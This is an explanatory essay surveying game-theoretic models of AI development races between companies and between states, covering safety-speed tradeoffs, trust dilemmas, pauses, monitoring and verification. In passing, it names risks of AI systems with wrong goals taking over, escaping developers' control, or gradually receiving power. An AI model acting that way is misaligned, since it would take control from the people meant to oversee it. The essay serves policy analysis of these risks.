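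Committing to caution also works better here than it did for the leader in the two-team example. According to UChicago Harris, a company that convincingly commits to more caution should lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The difference is probably due to how companies win in each model. Extra speed only improves a company's odds in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, so a cautious company still has some chance, while the 2013 leader loses for certain once its score falls below the laggard's.

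Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in development, since rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure to keep pace. Fudenberg and Koh mention another explanation, from critics of government intervention, that the rules could mainly protect the profits of established companies. A company with either motive would make the same request, so we can't infer its motive from the request alone.

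### The price of computing power

Governments and cloud providers can influence what developers pay for computing power, or compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether cheaper compute makes a race safer. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

- Performance is p = B × (compute spent on performance)^β.
- Safety is s = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × p^(−θ). This is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 4 means a probability of 4/5.

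A and B measure the developer's productivity, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with compute. The important parameter, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 2, a 1 percent rise in performance lowers the odds of safety by about 2 percent unless the developer spends more on safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

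If the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer only when θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of safety are 4 to 1, and a price cut leads a developer to double both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 2.8 to 1 and the probability of avoiding disaster drops from 80 to 74 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to about 4.8 to 1 and the probability to 83 percent. A tax on chips could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that results on some safety benchmarks improve with compute much as performance does, but they acknowledge there is far less research on safety.

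Subsidizing one developer can also raise or lower the risk of disaster. A very large subsidy brings the risk close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can spend freely on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If better performance is valuable in itself, the favored developer has a reason to keep pursuing it. A small subsidy may only intensify the race. When θ is moderately high, it is best to subsidize the more productive developer, since a wider gap reduces the pressure on the leader. When θ is very high, it is best not to subsidize either developer.

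Subsidizing the more careful developer is often not the safest choice, because it pushes a reckless rival to cut more corners, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for it. When one developer considers a disaster worse than the other does, subsidizing the less worried one is often safer, because the worried one won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up. Subsidizing the more careful developer is safer if one developer thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at many combinations of values but did not prove them, so exceptions are possible.

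### Does safety cost speed?

Nearly all of these results assume that a developer has to give up some speed to be safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* states that higher safety standards are costly to meet and so slow a company down. If each unit of safety in the two-team model reduces a team's score by k instead of 1, the leader's safety level becomes Δ/(k × e). With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and an enmity (e) of 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises that level from 0.3 to 0.6. Research that halves the speed lost per unit of safety therefore raises the leader's safety level as much as halving the enmity between the teams would. If safety work improves the product, k is negative, and every team takes full precautions however much it dislikes its rivals.

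Jensen and colleagues allow for this by letting θ be negative, and they give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* likewise argues that spending on AI safety is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and that fierce competition should make companies work hard to prevent many kinds of accident. But it argues that companies neglect research into unlikely catastrophes, and it cites a growing number of news stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories are limited evidence, because companies that don't rush their tests seldom make the news.

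Customers could also punish a company for failures. The earlier example had a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1. If the company that causes a disaster loses business worth 1, while its rival loses nothing, overtaking becomes much riskier for the laggard, so the leader can raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.8. This works only if the company at fault and its customers survive the disaster, since the punishment consists of customers switching suppliers.

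Customers also judge safety by the failures they see. They soon notice an AI system that gets one answer in a hundred badly wrong. But a system with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and during that time it looks as safe as a system with no such risk. A company that follows its customers' wishes could therefore spend more on safety every year while neglecting the catastrophes that these race models describe. The assumed trade-off between safety and speed looks wrong for everyday reliability, but reasonable for precautions whose benefits customers can't see.

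### What a single decision leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach their equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others. Their model gives only the end point, so it can't show how long this takes or whether an early accident would frighten the teams into stopping. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that their model holds constant how decisive the race is and what states know, although a race may become more decisive as research advances, and states can spy or publish. In the version Jensen and colleagues use, developers can't enter or fully leave the race.

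The model also treats leads as fixed. An article in Lawfare argues that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If copying cut a known lead from 0.3 to 0.15, the leader's safety level would halve, and a leader that expected this might be less eager to race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can lead companies to deploy too early, but that companies may also delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments.

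The biggest omission is that teams cannot respond to what a rival has done. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, both teams would gain if the leader took full precautions and the laggard agreed not to overtake. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.6, and the laggard 0.5 instead of 0.3. But the laggard could get almost 0.7 by breaking the agreement, and because each team decides only once, the leader could not punish it in a later round.

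## Models of two states deciding whether to race

People who disagree about whether the United States and China should race to AGI often also disagree about which game the two countries are playing. Those who favor racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, and those who favor restraint tend to see a trust dilemma, in which each country does better to hold back if the other does too. These games differ in only a few payoffs, which several recent models try to identify.

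### RAND's condition for racing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which gains speed by putting less effort into reducing risks. In the model, neither country knows the other's choice, and exactly one of them will develop AGI.

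- The country that develops AGI first gets A. The other gets B, which reflects what it gains by adopting AGI that its rival built.
- Countries that choose the same strategy have an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than one half.
- If either country accelerates, both pay a cost, c. It represents dangers such as misuse, war between great powers and loss of control over AI.

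Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B, and one that accelerates can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Acceleration is therefore better if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the gain from accelerating, which is the improvement in a country's chance of being first multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If the rival accelerates, both countries incur c whatever this one does, so accelerating is always better. Accelerating is therefore dominant whenever the inequality holds, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since both countries would avoid c if neither accelerated. When c is larger than the gain, joint restraint is an equilibrium as well as joint acceleration, and the game is a trust dilemma.

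Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the cost is below 20 and when it is above 20.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10: baseline | 60 | 30 |
| Cost of 10: accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| Cost of 30: baseline | 60 | 10 |
| Cost of 30: accelerate | 50 | 30 |

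With a cost of 30, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. In general, this threshold is the gain from accelerating divided by the cost, c. If the cost were 200, the threshold would be 10 percent.

In this model, a country should always match its rival's acceleration because a second accelerating country is assumed to add no risk. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations, and changing it can change a country's best choice. Suppose the harm to each country is 10 if one accelerates and 40 if both do. Accelerating alone is still worthwhile, but joining a rival that is already accelerating adds 30 to the harm for a gain of 20, so the game becomes chicken. If the harms are 30 and 60, a country should hold back whatever its rival does. To know which game it is in, a government therefore needs to know how much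 danger its own acceleration would add, as well as how dangerous AGI is overall.

### When AGI might arrive in any round

In a second version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress.

These interim returns can make joint restraint an equilibrium or stop it from being one. Suppose each country sticks to one strategy and the chance of AGI is 10 percent a round. With a cost of 10, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium if the baseline earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. That seems unlikely, since a faster developer usually has better products to sell, though acceleration might also waste money. With a cost of 30, joint restraint stops being an equilibrium if accelerating alone earns more than about 1.1 extra per round.

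Countries can also retaliate. Suppose both agree to hold back, and to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. Ignoring interim returns, a country that cheats gains 20 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the expected gain from cheating is 2, which is less than the loss of 10 it causes. Joint restraint can therefore last even though a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint fails if the chance of AGI in each round is above one half. Abraham and colleagues hold this chance constant, but if it rose as research advanced, an agreement that had worked for years could collapse when AGI looked close. Countries that foresaw the collapse would also have less reason to comply beforehand.

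### The argument for a trust dilemma

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a race would defeat itself. They grant the assumptions behind it, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. But a rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack before the leader finishes. A system strong enough to defeat a great power might also escape its developers' control, or let a few people in the winning country take over its government. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) reaches the same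 conclusion, according to Roussel and colleagues.

This argument is an objection to RAND's assumption that the cost of acceleration, c, doesn't depend on the prize, A − B. If superintelligence is dangerous because it is so powerful, c should rise with the prize. For example, if c is always half of A − B and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating is only a quarter of A − B, so joint restraint remains an equilibrium however large the prize becomes. This is a good reply to the claim that the stakes are too high not to race. But it doesn't show that c is large enough to sustain restraint, because c could rise with the prize and still be only a tenth of it.

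A trust dilemma also requires states to know what their rivals are doing. According to a summary of *The Manhattan Trap*, verification could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government program, but it doesn't describe the companies now leading the field well, because their most advanced research and commercial products depend on the same models.

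In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma that represents the views of people who favor racing, then change the payoffs in three steps. They caution that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view in favor of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
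| Racing is more dangerous than it seems | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

For the first step, they list five kinds of catastrophe. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, directly addresses only one of them, a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. The others are misuse of AGI to dominate the world, preventive war, a series of disruptions that together cause a collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each do what people want. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because there is little point in testing for dangerous capabilities if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems of each capability level for safety work.

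The second step is that the first country to build AGI might not get a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. That advantage might require being many levels of capability ahead, and rivals could steal the country's models or sabotage its data centers before it got there. If AI systems improved themselves very quickly, the leading country might lose control of them and have no advantage.

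The trust dilemma depends on the third step, which assumes that states can cooperate effectively, with verification and enforcement where necessary. After only the first two steps, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. With the final payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one third. The argument therefore supports building the means of cooperation more convincingly than it shows that restraint is already in each state's interest.

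### How bad a disaster would justify a pause

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be before a self-interested state chose a moratorium. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a disaster that lowers both states' payoffs by C. A pausing state is less likely to win, but if it does, there is no disaster.

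Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. At one of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time, and can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If it pauses too, it can expect 0.5. Pausing is better once C exceeds about 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent, so it is better only once C exceeds about 8.9. This gives three ranges:

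- If C is below 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Both thresholds fall if winning is less valuable or luck matters more. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

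A gap between the states can produce a fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose one state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. With W back at 1 and the original level of uncertainty, the leader pauses and the laggard races if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is willing to pause because it still wins 62 percent of the time. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. In this range, the laggard would need to be offered something in return for agreeing to a moratorium.

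The thresholds look low, since anyone who fears human extinction would presumably consider it far more than nine times as bad as a safe win is good. The first is low partly because, when both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. If a joint pause left both without it, and they valued that no more than a safe loss, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7. The model also assumes that pausing eliminates a 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys in which researchers estimated AI's risks in general, but a state deciding whether to pause needs to know how much of the risk a pause would remove.

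### Racing despite an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents the most pessimistic of these models, with a "suicide region" where rivals deploy AGI even though each expects to lose by doing so. Suppose AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, deployment costs 8, and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, both sides lose 200.

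The side that deploys can expect 0.8V − 40 − 8, and the side that waits while its rival deploys can expect −40. As in the model of companies racing to AGI, the shared loss cancels out, so deploying first is better than following whenever V is above 10. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 60. If V is 40, the first side to deploy can expect −16, but still deploys because following would be worth −40. Doubling the loss from a disaster to 400 widens the suicide region from values of V between 10 and 60 to values between 10 and 110.

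This seems to contradict RAND's result that a high enough cost makes restraint possible. The results differ because Abraham and colleagues let both countries hold back, while the preemption paper assumes the rival will accelerate. If both sides could wait and each valued that at 0, a side that expected its rival to wait would wait too, because 0 is better than −16. It would deploy only if it feared the rival was about to. The suicide region is therefore a trust dilemma in which neither side trusts the other.

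The preemption paper therefore dismisses pause agreements too quickly when it argues that they leave the payoffs unchanged. In a trust dilemma, an agreement can work by changing what each side expects the other to do. The paper acknowledges that verification could reassure a side whose rival is far from ready. It also warns that verification could have the opposite effect near the end of the race, because a laggard that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system.

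Sharing the prize would help with that last stage. With an equal split, neither side has a reason to deploy first. In the example, giving the follower about 45 percent would be enough to delay deployment until AGI was worth the combined risk to both sides.

### Losing to an authoritarian rival

The strongest argument for racing is that some defeats would be as permanent as a disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last indefinitely. Like Amodei, he wanted the United States to build a lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider the fear reasonable but reject the plan.

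In RAND's terms, this fear lowers B, the value of coming second. If B falls from 20 to −60 in the earlier example, the gain from accelerating rises from 20 to 40. A loss of 30 is then too small to justify restraint, and the trust dilemma turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is even stronger if the rival is already racing, since much of the accident risk then exists whatever the other state does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

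A government that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to race, because it expects a disaster to be less likely if it wins. The preemption paper calls the added value of winning the "saviour premium". If a disaster would be a loss of 200, and a government thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, building AGI first is worth an extra 20. The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the governments most worried about AI could be the most eager to win. Both governments can have this incentive, since each can believe it is the more careful one even though at least one must be wrong.

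Rendall and colleagues raise several objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. China might go to war before the United States finished, or reject American terms afterwards. The plan also depends on Washington using its lead for safety, and they say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. This last objection is the most damaging, because the lead would provide none of the protection Aschenbrenner promises if the government used it to go faster.

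### What each side has to believe

Much of the disagreement is over how long a lead would last. If rivals can copy or steal a breakthrough within months, A − B is small and racing achieves little, but if AI systems can improve themselves quickly, a short lead might become permanent. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting a rival's nuclear weapons. No country has had such a system, so there is little evidence to settle this.

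Estimates of the chance of losing control vary widely too. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A state that puts the risk of losing control near zero has little reason to hold back, while one that thinks racing would greatly increase that risk may prefer restraint even if it expects a permanent lead.

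Leaders act on their beliefs about whether superintelligence would bring dominance and whether humans could lose control of it. A leader who expects dominance but dismisses loss of control will see a prisoner's dilemma. One who takes both possibilities seriously may see a trust dilemma, and one who thinks superintelligence is science fiction has no reason to race for it. Rendall and colleagues point out that this skepticism makes preventive war less likely but also leads governments to neglect the risk from AI itself.

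Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. If one puts the expected harm from accelerating at 10 and the other puts it at 30, the first will accelerate regardless, and the second will accelerate in response. One unconvinced government is therefore enough to start a race. A government that wants restraint may do more good by sharing evidence of the danger with its rival than by promising to hold back.

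### More than two players

Two-player models make restraint look easier than it is. In the RAND example with a cost of 30, a country has to be two-thirds sure that its one rival will hold back. Suppose it has five rivals that decide independently, any one of which could make restraint fail by accelerating, and the payoffs are otherwise the same. The country then has to be about 92 percent sure that each rival will hold back.

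The least cautious player can also decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programs could compete at the frontier, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement between the United States and China might then need many more parties.

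Treating a country as one player hides its companies' separate interests. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies, but a company may want to accelerate when its government would prefer restraint. The company can also influence what its government believes. Rendall and colleagues doubt the claim that China is racing to superintelligence, and say that technology companies do much of the lobbying behind it. A company that benefits from lighter regulation has a reason to exaggerate a foreign threat, but in a two-state model, the resulting fear is a given. Elected leaders also have their own incentives. Roussel and colleagues note that a party facing a presidential election every four years may favor policies that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

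Additional states can make racing less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AGI doesn't give its owner a decisive advantage, the winner can't dominate a coalition of all the other countries, and they may catch up. The prospect of such a coalition would make coming second less frightening, which raises B and weakens the case for racing.

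## Models in which rivals watch and respond over time

The threat of retaliation can sustain restraint in RAND's repeated game, but it works less well if a rival is slow to notice cheating. In one prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4. After each round, there is an even chance of another. Both sides again hold back until one of them races, and then both race for good. A side that holds back can expect 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which totals 6. A side that cheats gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5, so it does better to hold back. But if its rival takes two rounds to notice, the expected total from cheating rises to 6.5, and the threat no longer sustains restraint.

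Game theorists call this restraint self-enforcing because no court enforces it. The payoffs in the example stay the same in every round, whereas in AI both capability and danger grow as development continues.

### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model includes that growth. In the model, each company can see how capable the other is, and a disaster would end both companies' profits.

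- Each company chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change it at any time.
- A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed, g, which is between 0 and 1.
- There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. If either is above it, both face the same hazard, which depends on how far above it the more capable company is.
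- A company's profits grow at rate α when it races and shrink at rate β when its rival races, with α larger than β.

The racing strategy is to go at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two companies that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. A company that is behind races to catch up with its rival. A company that is ahead may race a little further, but then pauses to let its rival or the threshold catch up. In some situations the leader does better by continuing to race, so the strategy doesn't always end in pacing.

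The simplest case has a constant hazard, λ, anywhere above the threshold. Suppose the companies start level and exactly at the threshold. Profits that start at 1 a year and grow at rate n are worth 1/(r − n) today, where r is the rate at which companies discount the future. If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger, so each company is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard reduces their value just as extra discounting would, so each company is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Joint pacing is therefore worth more than joint racing if

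λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the profit growth that both companies give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.06, the right side equals 0.03, so joint pacing pays more when the hazard is above 3 percent a year.

This only compares joint payoffs. It doesn't by itself make pacing an equilibrium, because a company might do even better by racing while its rival paces. The table shows what each course is worth, in years of starting profit, if α is 0.10, β is 0.04 and r is 0.10. (These values are invented.)

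| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Racing while the rival keeps pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 14.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| 4% a year | 14.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| 6% a year | 14.3 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

At a hazard of 4 percent, a company that breaks away gains if its rival never responds (16.7 against 14.3) and loses if its rival immediately starts racing too (12.5). So pacing depends on the response. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when companies respond in this way, pacing is an equilibrium whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. They find three regions, which with these numbers are as follows:

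- Below 3 percent, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between 3 and 5 percent, both strategies are equilibria. Both companies would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- Above 5 percent, which is (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. A company at the threshold with a small lead would gain by pacing until its rival drew level, even if the rival never slowed down.

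If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate that would give joint racing the same value.

Restraint is therefore easier when the technology is more dangerous, but the companies consider only the danger to their profits. At a hazard of 2 percent a year, they race despite an 18 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall from 3 and 5 percent to 1.2 and 2 percent.

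Companies can also wait too long to pause. With a hazard of 4 percent, two level companies that have already passed the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about two years. If it needs longer, they keep racing, because the lost profit and the danger during the wait outweigh the benefit of pausing.

The model makes pacing look easier than it would be in practice, because both companies in it know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how much capability current safety methods can handle. If one developer estimates a higher threshold than its rival does, the rival could see it as racing when it believes it is pacing.

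### Hidden progress

Companies can also keep their best models to themselves. In another version of the model, a rival sees new capability only when the company deploys it, after a fixed lag. A company can then build a lead before anyone responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. With the invented values above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can remain an equilibrium with a lag of up to about nine years at a hazard of 4 percent, four years at 3.5 percent, and nine months at 3.1 percent. At 5 percent or more, pacing is an equilibrium whatever the lag, because a company is no better off racing even if its rival never responds.

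Real lags may do more harm than these figures indicate, because in the model capability brings neither profit nor danger until a company deploys it, whereas AI companies already use unreleased models to speed up their own research. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Even if companies could see each other's progress, two equally advanced companies that expect each other to race would still race, because a company that slows down alone loses profit without lowering the frontier.

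Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model decide only once. When companies can keep adjusting, visibility also has a benefit, because a company that speeds up can expect its rival to speed up in return.

Both effects could operate in the same race. A company that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, but it also has a reason not to if it knows the rival is watching and has time to respond. Near the end of the race, the rival has less time to respond, so the one-decision result is likely to be the better guide.

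Faster news can also backfire when rivals don't trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that can stop developing but can't restart, and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. In this model, the danger comes from advancing, so it ends when both stop. If news is slow enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because a company that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps developing, unaware that it stopped.

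Suppose each company also fears that its rival will never stop. If a company would quickly learn that its rival had stopped, it loses little by waiting for proof, and if both wait, neither stops. In one of the paper's examples, each company sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Both can still stop together if the average delay in learning that a rival has stopped is more than about 2.3 periods. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, waiting for proof is too tempting and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, though only at certain levels of trust.

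### How long a rival has to respond

Detecting a rival's cheating helps only if there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much time two countries would have during an agreed pause if the leader starts six months ahead. A follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up, because it gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as it gets closer.

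But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so secret development gets faster. After one year of the pause, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months.

Each country values the pause at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If one country cheats and the other catches it in time, the other restarts its own program and both countries race openly. A 32 percent chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. But as the time available to catch a cheat shrinks, keeping that chance at 32 percent takes more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by about 0.86 at the start and by 1.5 at month 18.9. That cancels the whole gain from pausing instead of racing, so the countries would no longer agree to the pause. Halving the loss from monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8,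 and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

These dates depend on payoffs and growth rates that Gan assumed, so the direction of the result is more useful than the number of months. The model also sets a low standard for deterrence, because a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that feared even one breakout would want much more monitoring. On the other hand, the model treats a temporary loss of the lead as a defeat. In its simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while its rival cheated would still reach the final milestone first.

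### Short races and long ones

Evolutionary game theory assumes that players copy whoever is doing well, rather than working out their best strategies as in the models so far. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to imitate the more successful ones. Some always take precautions, and some never do. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they take precautions in the first round and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

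Developers earn some income each round, and finishing the last round wins a large prize. Skipping precautions saves money and makes a developer s times as fast, but with probability p the developer suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Others may also discover unsafe work in any round, and the developer then earns nothing for that round.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth 1 per round to a safe developer that wins it alone. Two safe developers share it and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and get 0.75 × (1 − p) each. If only one is unsafe, it gets 1.5 × (1 − p) and the safe one gets nothing.

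Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if p is below 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent. Unsafe development spreads if it does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which is true if p is below 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. This gives three zones:

- Below 33 percent, developers skip precautions and are better off for it.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they skip precautions although all would do better if everyone took them.
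- Above 78 percent, they take precautions without any regulation.

With more than two developers, the middle zone grows and the zone where developers voluntarily choose safety disappears, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

Copying a rival's last move doesn't help in a short race, because the unsafe developer gains a lead in the first round that the other can't make up. In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and the safe and conditionally safe strategies dominate. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, an earlier draft by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), reports that reciprocity works in long races even when monitoring is weak. But "weak monitoring" here means only that unsafe developers seldom lose a round's income. The simulated developers always know their rival's last move, so the result doesn't show that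 restraint can survive when rivals can't see each other's moves.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the middle zone of a short race, and that in some long races a regulator should encourage more risk-taking. A later summary, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), warns that punishing all unsafe development in a short race can suppress beneficial innovation. This advice is sound only if the developers bear the risks, because the simulations measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. A setback hits the developer responsible or, in an extension, the other racers. Counting harm to the public would make precautions worthwhile at much lower values of p. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the same limitation.

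### Three companies and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster companies advance when they compete than when they are all bound by one rule. In the model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The earlier a company finishes, the better its odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any company wipes out what all three stand to gain.

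The racing companies use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximizes their combined payoff cuts the research share to 0.06 percent, nearly a halt. The companies then finish in 69 months, with a 5.8 percent chance of catastrophe. If every company also raised the share it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance under the common rule would fall to 4.1 percent. The benefit depends on accepting a long delay. A common rule that could delay the finish by at most 12 months would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47 percent.

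Several of these figures are inputs to the model. A worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the source for the number of companies, the 18 months, the 75 percent, and an estimate that strict safety reviews would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share and then set the strength of competition so that companies would choose it. He also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half of what the industry stands to gain, and that the danger ends at the final milestone. The model's results are the effects of changing the rules, such as the 69 months and the 5.8 percent.

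Besides ordinary impatience, companies race because of the contest for the prize and an externality: each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Gan measures both effects by asking how much one more month of delay must lower cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) for a company to accept it. Under the common rule, the required cut is 0.0025. A racing company requires 0.083, of which 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from the externality and 0.075 from the contest.

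The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Removing the externality alone cuts it to 33 percent, so removing the contest second accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The two answers average 65 percent. They differ because the causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the hazard, so removing either cause makes the other much weaker.

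### One company's restraint, open publication and audits

If only one company adopts the 0.06 percent research share, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about 27 percent of the one that a common rule would bring. If the prize were a smaller part of what a company stands to gain, slight restraint by one company would make its rivals speed up.

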